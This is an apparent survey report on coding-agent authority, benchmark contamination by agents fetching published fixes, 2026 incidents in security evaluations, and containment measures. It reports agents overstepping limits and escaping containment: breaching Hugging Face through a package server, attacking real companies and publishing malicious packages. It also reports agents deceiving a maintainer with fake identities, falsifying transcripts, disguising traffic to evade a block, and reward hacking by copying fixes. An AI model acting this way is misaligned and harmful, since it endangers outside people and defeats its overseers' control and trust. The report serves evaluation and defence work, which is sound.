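To see the effect of these choices, suppose mini-SWE-agent is fixing the login form from django-11790, with bash as its only tool in the first three settings. The laptop belongs to a developer who has saved several logins. The containers hold Django, its history and the scaffold. They have no folders from the host, and their only credential is the key for the model.

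| Setting | Can read | Can change | Can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | The developer's other projects, SSH keys and saved logins; the public web | The developer's files, including scripts that run at the next login; code hosts and cloud accounts with saved logins | Any internet address; the local network; other programs on the laptop |
| Container with open network | The container's files and Git history; the public web | Files in the container; outside services that accept changes without a login | Any internet address; perhaps the host's local network |
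| Container that reaches only the model | The container's files and Git history | Files in the container | The model's provider |
| The same container plus an outside web tool | The container's files and Git history; pages the tool returns | Files in the container; anything a web request through the tool can trigger | The model's provider; through the tool, any site it can fetch |

The task and the necessary edit are the same in every row. The first three rows also have the same tool list, so a reader couldn't tell from the label "bash-only" alone whether the agent had access to the developer's cloud account.

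Moving from the laptop to a container removes the most authority in this example, mainly because the saved logins stay on the laptop, but this depends on how the container is set up. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes a container with API keys in its environment, access to internal services and a shared file system that the agent can write to. An agent in that container could do nearly as much damage as one on the laptop.

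Closing the network prevents the agent from downloading the published fix or sending files to an outside server. But the container still needs a connection to the model because the scaffold runs inside it, and the scaffold's API key is probably there too. A command could use that key to send the provider a separate request with the provider's own web search turned on, which would let the agent read the web even though its scaffold has no web tool. To prevent this, the key's owner would have to turn off web search for the account or keep the key outside the container.

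A web tool also sends information out. To fetch a page, it sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain text from a file, as in `https://example.com/?note=...`. A search also sends the query's text to the search company. Fan and colleagues classify `web_fetch` as read-only, which is accurate for the project's files. But some servers delete a record or confirm an order when they receive a request for a particular address, so fetching a page can change something elsewhere.

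### The patch is a way out

Even when an agent has no network access, other people's computers run the code in its patch. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, this happens within minutes. Dan and colleagues block network access while the agent works but restore it for the verifier, because 32 tasks download dependencies during testing. If the login-form patch included a line that sends a web request, the request could go out when the hidden tests load `forms.py`. It could include the hidden tests themselves, which the verifier has just copied into the same container. The agent's run is over by then, so the agent wouldn't see a reply, but whoever controls the server would receive the request.

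The patch audit that Dan and colleagues describe looks for forged dependencies, which is a different problem. The fresh container does limit what the patch can damage, since little in the container is valuable apart from the tests.

Outside a benchmark, a patch can have much more authority than the agent that wrote it. A developer who tries the patch runs it under a personal account, with the saved logins from the first row of the table. A build system may run it with the credentials for publishing a release, and after the release it runs on users' computers. The patch can do damage even if the agent had no bad intent. For example, a clean-up function with a wrong path might delete only a few temporary files in the container but irreplaceable files on a laptop.

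A patch has one advantage over a shell command, because a reviewer can read it before anyone runs it. This safeguard is weaker if the developer runs the tests before reading the changes.

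## Agents that look up the published fix

Most coding benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed in public, so the answer to each task is usually on GitHub. An agent with a shell can look for that answer if its container includes the project's later commits or has internet access. The score then reflects both how well the agent repairs code and how well it finds existing fixes.

### Later commits in the repository

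When a benchmark's builders set a repository back to the base commit, Git still keeps the later commits. An ordinary `git log` doesn't list them because it starts at the current commit and works backwards. But Git can also list the commits on every branch and tag, and an agent that finds the fix this way can print it.

In 2025, issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page reported that agents were looking up the published fix. The maintainers' existing code for removing later repository history had missed some of it, so they released corrected containers. They thought the problem had affected very few agents, and only a small part of those agents' runs, but they had only searched old trajectories quickly and had no automatic way to check the rest.

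In November, SWE-bench (2025) published a check of all submissions for SWE-bench Verified. A script counted the patches that contained the whole reference fix word for word, apart from comments. The average submission matched on 6.7 percent of tasks, or about 34 of 500, and the highest matched on 13 percent, apart from one outlier at 78.7 percent. The outlier's file contained 2,236 predictions instead of 500, and on the 500 Verified tasks, 3.2 percent matched.

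So wholesale copying looks unlikely in those submissions. But the script can't detect an agent that rewords a fix it has read, and some matches don't come from copying. For example, an agent that repairs Django's username validator by replacing `$` with `\Z` will probably reproduce the developers' patch without having seen it.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. One user reported it on GitHub in 2025, and Connor Adams of Poolside, a company that sells its own coding models, reported it again in 2026. Poolside noticed the flaw while training its Laguna M.1 model, when the model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20 percent over a weekend to about 64 percent, enough for first place on the leaderboard (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*). Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The agent was searching the history for commits related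 to its task and reading the fix.

Training can teach this habit, because a copied patch that passes earns the same reward as an original one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes similar behaviour in Qwen3-32B trained in containers that still held later commits. A model trained without access to later commits may gain nothing from having it. In *SWE-Master* (2026), researchers blocked history commands throughout training, and their model did slightly worse when they lifted the block. They suspect it had never learned to use the commands well for this purpose.

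*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares runs on SWE-Bench Pro with and without the later commits in the containers. Removing them lowered Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 57.45 to 50.58 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.32.

Opus 4.6 had used `git show` to open the commit with the fix on 4.67 percent of tasks. Even if every lookup turned a failure into a pass, that would account for only 4.67 of the 6.87 points it lost. The rest may come from other commands that display the same commit, or from noise between runs.

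The prompt had a larger effect. When researchers told two Qwen models to inspect the Git history, the models scored 17 and 21 percent (presumably percentage points) higher than in cleaned containers. Many ordinary prompts for coding agents could include the same advice.

### Lookups over an open network

After Adams and colleagues removed the later commits, they found agents looking for the fix on GitHub. When they tried blocking GitHub, agents turned to web archives, another code host and package registries, which distribute later releases of the same software. Not every attempt to find the fix succeeded. The block also disrupted the benchmark's setup and grading, which needed GitHub to install dependencies.

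Liu and Han had the same problem when they compared scaffolds. Their first runs had web access, and they later searched the tool calls for signs that an agent had retrieved the published fix, such as the text of the pull request or the corrected file. DeepSeek and Qwen agents had retrieved it in 312 of 439 trials (71 percent), and Claude models in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen agents edited a file after the lookup in 310 of those 312 trials, and in 152 trials they cited the number of the task's own issue or pull request.

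The DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the fix in 71 percent of their trials. The trials that fetched it passed 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent (coincidentally the same figure) for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded the pass rates from all their runs with web access.

The 25-point gap doesn't show how much the lookups raised the score, because the agents themselves determined which trials had one. Let $F$ be the trials that fetched the fix and $N$ those that never used the network. If $Y_1$ is the result of a trial with the fix and $Y_0$ its result without the fix, then

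$$E[Y_1 \mid F] - E[Y_0 \mid N] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid F]}_{\text{effect of the fix}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid F] - E[Y_0 \mid N]}_{\text{difference between the groups}}$$

The left side is the 25 points. Nobody observed $E[Y_0 \mid F]$, the pass rate the first group would have had without the fix. If it was 60 percent, the lookups raised that group's pass rate by 36 points, and if it was 85 percent, they raised it by 11.

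The bias could go either way. Agents may search more when they are stuck, which would put the harder tasks in the first group and make the gap too small. But a clearly described bug may be easier both to find online and to fix, which would make the gap too large. The models and task sets may also be unevenly split between the groups. In the later offline runs, the two Qwen models solved 67 to 79 percent of the larger task set but only 22 to 44 percent of the hard tasks, so even a moderate imbalance could shift the gap by several points. The comparison also leaves out trials that used the network for something other than fetching the fix.

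A better design is to run the same agents on the same tasks with the network open and closed. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, did this for its repository tasks with five combinations of model and scaffold. With the network open, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and the researchers found direct reuse of that code in the trajectories they read.

### How often agents do it

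The highest lookup rate for a Claude model comes from Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Another model, which was not told whether the patch had passed, read each trajectory and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer.

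In the audit, Opus found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of all trajectories and in the Git history in 9 percent. The article's headline figure of 63 percent counts only successful runs. At the reported pass rate of 87.1 percent, Opus retrieved the fix in about 400 of 637 successful runs.

| Model and benchmark | What researchers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen models, SWE-bench Verified (Liu and Han) | Fetched the fix from the web | 71% |
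| Claude models, SWE-bench Verified (Liu and Han) | Fetched the fix from the web | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro (Jain) | Found the fix on the web | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro (Jain) | Found the fix in the history | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5, SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Dan and colleagues) | Contacted a code host | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Dan and colleagues) | Downloaded the task's own repository | 3.9% |
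| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*) | Opened the fixing commit | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*) | Opened the fixing commit | 5.3% |

Taken alone, Liu and Han's results might suggest that Claude models don't look up fixes, but Cursor's audit suggests that one of them does so most of the time. The studies used different Claude models, benchmarks and ways of detecting a lookup, so the rates don't describe fixed traits of a model. The prompt probably matters too, since Jain reports that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. The 9 percent figure is also specific to Cursor's containers, which predated SWE-bench's repair of the history problem.

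### Scores once the routes are closed

Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model, with the network open, copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in the original SWE-Bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, a loss of 114 passes, or 15.6 percentage points on the 731 public tasks. This doesn't count any tasks that changed from fail to pass.

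Chance probably accounts for some of the 114. At the rates Liu and Han measured in reruns of their larger task set, about 15 to 30 of the 351 would have failed the second time even with access to GitHub.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) is a separate repair of the benchmark. According to Dan and colleagues, when the repair blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If chance were the only cause, the 201 changes should have split about evenly. The net loss is 171 tasks, or about 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

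Cursor reran two benchmarks in a stricter setup with no earlier or later history and no network access except to package registries. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent and Composer 2.5's from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

Opus's score fell by 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks, far fewer than the roughly 400 successes in which it had retrieved the fix. Dan and colleagues also found that the model could still solve about two thirds of the tasks whose fixes it had copied. Agents evidently look up many fixes they could have written themselves, so the share of runs with a lookup greatly overstates how much the score depends on lookups.

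The score drop in Cursor's comparison is an imperfect measure of copying. The stricter setup also removes older commits and online documentation, which an agent may use honestly, so the drop could overstate copying. Access to package registries could have the opposite effect, since Adams and colleagues saw agents look for corrected code there.

Blocking agents' access to published fixes can also change how models compare. The table shows some of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages.

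| Model (effort setting) | Standard setup | Strict setup | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | −9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09% | 79.26% | −3.8 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | −4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | −0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | −7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | −3.4 |

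Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard setup but by only 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared. Composer 2.5 was level with GPT-5.4 in the standard setup but 3.6 points behind it in the strict one. Differences of three or four points could be noise, but the changes for Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and for Composer are larger.

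On SWE-Bench Pro, Cursor's results conflict with the history experiment described earlier. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's stricter setup, but in the other study, removing later commits alone lowered its score by 6.87 points. Cursor's prompt may have led the model to look at the history less often.

Cursor and Poolside both have a commercial interest in this subject. Cursor competes with Anthropic's coding products, and Jain's article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. Poolside benefits if readers distrust the leaderboards that larger companies lead. But both companies published results that made their own models look worse. Composer had the largest SWE-Bench Pro drop in Cursor's study, and Poolside gave up what would have been a first-place score. Dan and colleagues, who maintain SWE-Bench Pro and had no reason to exaggerate its flaws,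 found an effect of similar size.

### When a lookup counts as cheating

Working developers often check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and applying an existing fix is usually better than writing a new one. An agent told only to "fix this issue" has no reason to behave differently. Jain describes a task from jq, a data-processing tool, in which the copy of jq installed in the container was newer than the source code under repair. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with that copy, inferred that a later version had fixed it and went looking for the fix.

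The resulting score is misleading even when the agent breaks no rule. People use these benchmarks to predict how an agent will handle a new bug, for which no later commit exists. A pass earned by looking up the fix is little evidence that the agent can repair code itself.

The case for calling a lookup cheating is stronger when the prompt forbids it. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from elsewhere in the Git project. In early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to lookups, the sentence reduced lookups but did not stop them. They give no figures. They argue that the instruction is still useful because it removes the excuse of an unclear prompt and makes a penalty fair.

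Some of Liu and Han's agents may also have disobeyed instructions. The paper describes moving the offline condition "from the prompt to the network layer", which suggests that the agents had instructions to work offline when they fetched the fixes. If so, the 71 percent figure measures how often agents disobeyed as well as how often they retrieved a fix.

Trying to get around a block is even harder to excuse. In one run by Dan and colleagues, Gemini could reach only the model provider's address, so it disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the provider. The network blocked the request.

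Researchers also disagree about which sources should be off limits. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans agents from using `git log` or `git show`. Where a scaffold can't disable these commands, the researchers search the trajectory afterwards and mark any successful run that used one as failed. This rule is simple to enforce, but it also fails an agent that read an old commit to learn why a line of code exists. The researchers also ban web access and accept that some agents will then miss context that the issue links to.

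*BeyondSWE* (2026) removes only the history that came after the target commit. In its own SWE-bench runs, Epoch AI removes what came after the date of the original issue. This seems the better rule, because it removes only what a developer could not have had at the time. It is easy to apply to a Git repository but much harder on the web, where old and new pages are mixed.

Even a rule based on dates leaves borderline cases. In a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task on path tracing, a way of computing realistic images, Poolside's agent found a small, well-known path tracer on its author's website and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues don't consider this clear cheating, since recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. Another case they report is much closer to copying the answer. Kobe Chen and the team behind Harbor, a program for running agent benchmarks,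 found that in a task about the game Zork, GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the moves in the video it had to transcribe.

It is also unclear whether an unsuccessful search should be flagged. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reproduces a run in which an agent recalled that the video software FFmpeg had a published fix, found that it had no network access, and searched the repository for later commits without finding any. The search could not have helped its patch, so the grade is sound, but a developer studying how the agent behaves with an open network would want a record of the attempt. Adams and colleagues have not decided whether their judge models should flag every attempt or only successful ones.

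Private code makes public lookups much less likely, which is one reason Jain prefers it for benchmarks. But an agent that can log in to the service hosting the code can still look up the fix there. Superconductor, a company that tested coding agents on tasks from its own codebase, found 12 runs in which agents looked for the merged fix, ten with Grok 4.5 and two with Composer 2.5. The agents searched the local history and used GitHub's command-line tool to find the company's pull requests.

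## Test runs that reached outside systems in 2026

An agent that looks up a published fix usually only reads a public page. In 2026, some agents under test also broke into companies' computers, published malicious code and tried to deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. This happened mainly in security evaluations, where the task is to attack a computer system, rather than in software engineering benchmarks. In all of these tests, the testers had turned off the classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity in released models) to measure what the models could do without them.

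### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known security flaw in a test program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in its research environment worked in containers with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The containers had no direct internet access and installed software through a package server on OpenAI's network.

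The agents used the package server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 production workers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents' authority was therefore much greater than "no direct internet access" suggests, because it included whatever they could make the server do.

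OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, an agent in a training run tried to attack the package server to get online files that it needed for a spreadsheet task but couldn't open. Later that month, other agents reached the internet through the server. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The server failed in early July under the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed security evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

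The spreadsheet task is the most relevant of these to ordinary coding agents, because it had nothing to do with security.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated from one another.

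Many of these agents had impossible tasks, in which no attack could succeed through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Relative to their number, they came up about 47 times as often as the others:

$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

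Sources disagree about what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Agents could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks within hours of setting up the message board, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.

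The second account seems more likely, since stolen answers would have added little to the ones the agents already had. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents were trying to fool. An accurate description of the scorer might have prevented the break-in, although the agents would then probably have submitted their answers and passed.

The investigation was limited mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* noted that these agents were mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and that the investigators could not query the research model.

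The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues evaluated a set of them and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Studies that search trajectories for copied fixes rely on the same kind of record.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model, stopped running ExploitGym and removed the package server from this environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk runs, with two separate layers of network control, and it is extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

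### Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All six involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The agent had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

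The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact the network was open, and the prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs, attacked a company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
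- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

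Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open network, so one can't calculate from the six runs how often a model with an open network attacks outsiders.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It also thinks Mythos 5 should not have tried so hard to publish the package, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The company stopped all its security evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor evaluation transcripts continuously and check its vendors more strictly. It also suggests that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

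Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case involving OpenAI and Irregular, in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the sandboxes in these cases had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. This account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that neither it nor Irregular knew the network was open. OpenAI and Irregular are preparing a paper on how to contain models during tests.

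### The UK AI Security Institute's runs with an open network

AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security exercises. It deliberately gave the agents outside network access so they could download tools. The agents ran in virtual machines separated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. But in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

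| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

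Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 21 percent of its runs, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, and a single early run may have raised the count.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid acting on the open internet or deceiving people, but the prompt named the networks in and out of scope, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within that scope. AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

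AISI's technical report prints the prompt in full. The security writer Bruce Schneier read it and thought the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). A commenter on his post quotes a line telling agents not to give up if their first approach fails. Coding agents also tried to look up fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working.

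The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it through general monitoring on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that every task can be solved in the intended way.

### What is known about the agents' setups

The public accounts disclose different parts of the setup. OpenAI lists the tools in its research environment and explains the network in detail, but does not include the ExploitGym prompt. Anthropic summarises its prompt but does not describe the tools or scaffold. AISI published its prompt, and its incident post explains the network and safeguards but does not list the agents' tools.

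| | OpenAI, ExploitGym | Anthropic, Irregular's tests | AISI, cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shell, Python, browser, package installer (general list) | Not described | Tools the agent could download |
| Network | No direct internet; shared package server | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Task | Attack a test program through a specified flaw | Find a flag in a simulated network | Solve a challenge in a simulated network |
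| Instructions about the internet | Not published | "No internet access" (false) | No ban on acting against outsiders |
| Safeguards missing | Classifiers, product system prompt, automatic review of actions | Classifiers and live monitoring | Developers' classifiers |

These accounts can't show whether a different set of tools would have changed the outcome. The network settings are much better documented and were probably more important, since a shell is enough to contact an outside computer.

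### Configuration error or model behaviour

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called AISI's results "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and disabled classifiers. The test setup also explains Anthropic's cases fairly well. A model told it has no internet access has some reason to treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise, and security exercises often include realistic company names and websites.

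But configuration can't explain why agents in similar settings acted so differently. Of AISI's 122 runs, 112 had no unsanctioned actions. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real, while Anthropic's research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison, and the models were in different scenarios. In OpenAI's incident, agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task, while at least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

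Configuration also explains OpenAI's incident less well, because the network was supposed to be closed and agents had to defeat controls to get out. In its summary of the report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

An explanation based only on the model's behaviour also doesn't account for the concentration on unsolved tasks or the effect of changing the scaffold. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the scaffold and system prompt from one of its products could reduce the rate to less than 1 percent of that seen with the plainer prompts it uses for research models.

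This is the most direct evidence from the incidents that a scaffold can affect such behaviour, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together. The product's prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, so the prompt alone may have produced the effect. OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. The main research model was probably not part of the test, because OpenAI had shut it down by 25 July. A useful follow-up would change the prompt, the scaffold and the share of impossible tasks one at a time, on a network that cannot reach outside systems.

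The two explanations are also hard to separate because faulty training configurations can produce the behaviour. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to set a post on a test website to a particular time, but the website had no control for doing so. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs, especially when the expected tools or internet access were missing.

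Repairing the environment does not undo the training a model has already done in it. On 8 July, two days after OpenAI had rebuilt the package server, agents set up a new message board. Their model had trained while the earlier message board and route to the internet were available.

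## Ways to limit authority, and their effect on scores

Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do. Instructions, command rules and approval prompts are supervision, and when they fail, the agent still has its full authority. A closed network or a restricted account removes some of that authority. Benchmarks and coding products usually combine several limits.

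| Limit | What it removes | Who or what enforces it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Permission only | The model | Very little |
| Network allowlist | Contact with all other addresses | A firewall or proxy outside the agent's control | Downloads, and tests that use the web |
| Removal of later commits | Published fixes stored in the repository | Whoever prepares the container | Research into old code, if older commits go too |
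| Unprivileged account | Changes to system files | The operating system | Installing system packages |
| Tool list without a shell | Running commands | The scaffold | Reproducing bugs and running tests |
| Rules for each command | Commands that match a rule | The scaffold | Harmless commands that match |
| Human approval | Actions that a person refuses | A person | Long unattended runs |

### Instructions in the prompt

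A prompt instruction is easy to add, but it limits an agent only if the model follows it. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, wanted to test agents without their file-editing tools. Claude Code has a setting that disables individual tools. OpenAI's Codex CLI has no such setting for its editing tool, `apply_patch`, so the researchers told the agent in the prompt not to use it. In an audit of one round of SWE-bench runs, agents used the tool 7 times in one restricted condition and 4 times in another, compared with 344 times when they were free to use it.

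The offline rule in Liu and Han's early runs worked much less well. DeepSeek and Qwen agents looked up the published fix in most trials, while Claude models hardly ever did. Comparing the models would therefore have meant comparing some that had the answers with others that mostly didn't. Liu and Han blocked the network instead, which puts every model in the same position whether or not it follows instructions.

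Staying offline also limits an agent more than avoiding `apply_patch` does. An agent that can't use `apply_patch` can make the same edit through the shell, but an agent that stays offline has no substitute for the published fix. The studies used different models, so this may not be the whole explanation.

### A network that opens and closes

Dan and colleagues set network access separately for each phase of a run. The container can reach the public internet during setup, but only the model provider's hostname while the agent works. It regains public access when the verifier runs, because verifying some tasks requires it.

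Liu and Han also used an allowlist. For the Claude Opus runs, they sent traffic through a proxy that allowed connections only to the model's API while the agent worked. Once grading began, the proxy allowed connections to any address.

If the verifier runs in the agent's own container, reopening the network for grading could give internet access to a background job that the agent left running. The scaffold can prevent this by ending the agent's processes first or by grading only in a fresh container.

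A closed network also breaks legitimate work. Liu and Han dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests, because their verifier calls a public web service and hangs when the service is unreachable. Leaving out eight of 500 tasks can change a pass rate by at most 1.6 percentage points, but that is as large as some reported differences between scaffolds.

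Agents may also need to install packages, so Liu and Han's allowlist included the host machine, which served a mirror (a local copy) of a package registry. But a complete mirror of Python's registry would still include later releases of Django, which contain the fixes for Django tasks. Whoever runs the mirror would have to leave out later versions of the project under repair.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets agents connect only to the model's address, and some agents forged dependencies they couldn't download. Dan and colleagues also added environment details, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a dependency, to five task instructions.

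Sometimes the scaffold itself needs the network. OpenCode's `grep` and `glob` tools fail offline unless ripgrep, the search program OpenCode normally downloads, is already installed. Liu and Han installed it for their main results but also report runs without it.

| Model and tasks | Approximate change in OpenCode's pass rate without ripgrep (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, hard tasks | −11 |
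| Qwen3.8-27B, hard tasks | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard tasks | +4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, other tasks | −2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, other tasks | +2 |

The missing program had no consistent effect on the score, probably because OpenCode agents can also search with `grep` in the shell.

OpenCode's `webfetch` tool stayed on the list during the offline runs, though it could reach no public website.

### Removing the fix from the history

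Deleting the branches that contain later commits doesn't remove the commits. Git keeps them for a while, and its reflog, a local record of where each branch has pointed, may still list them.

Yang and colleagues reduce the repository to a single commit that has no parent and contains the current files. They then delete all other branches and tags, the reflogs and any links to other stores of Git data. Finally, they run `git gc --prune=now`, which permanently deletes everything the remaining commit doesn't use. They repeat the process before each new agent starts and give the commit fixed dates so it has the same identifier every time.

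This removes the published fix, but it also removes all the older commits, so an agent can no longer use `git log` or `git blame` to find out when and why a line changed. Epoch AI avoids this by cutting off the history at the date of the issue, although the person preparing the container then has to check more carefully that no later commit remains.

### Accounts and sandboxes

An unprivileged account can't change system files. In a container, this would normally stop the agent from replacing `python3` with a script that prints `PASSED`, a trick that worked against SWE-Bench Pro's original verifier. The agent could still repair Django if its account owned the repository.

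Running the agent from an account without administrator access would usually prevent it from installing system packages, which some Terminal-Bench tasks require. It wouldn't block network access or hide files that every account can read. There seems to be no published comparison of pass rates with and without administrator access.

A sandbox can set narrower limits than an account. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses shell commands can reach. The limits apply even to scripts whose text doesn't reveal which files they open. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

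Yang and colleagues protect files in another way. They make the original repository and Python environment read-only and store the agent's changes in a separate layer on top. The files look ordinary to the agent, which can edit or delete them. The researchers discard the layer before the next agent starts, so any damage to those files lasts for only one run.

### Rules for each command

Many coding products let users write rules that allow a command, refuse it or require approval. Fan and colleagues' scaffold has a layer of such rules. Rules that match the text of a command can miss a different command with the same effect. Figures from Claude Code suggest another weakness, which is that users write very broad rules.

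According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent had a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts with `python`. Since Python can start other programs and change files, such a rule is nearly the same as allowing everything.

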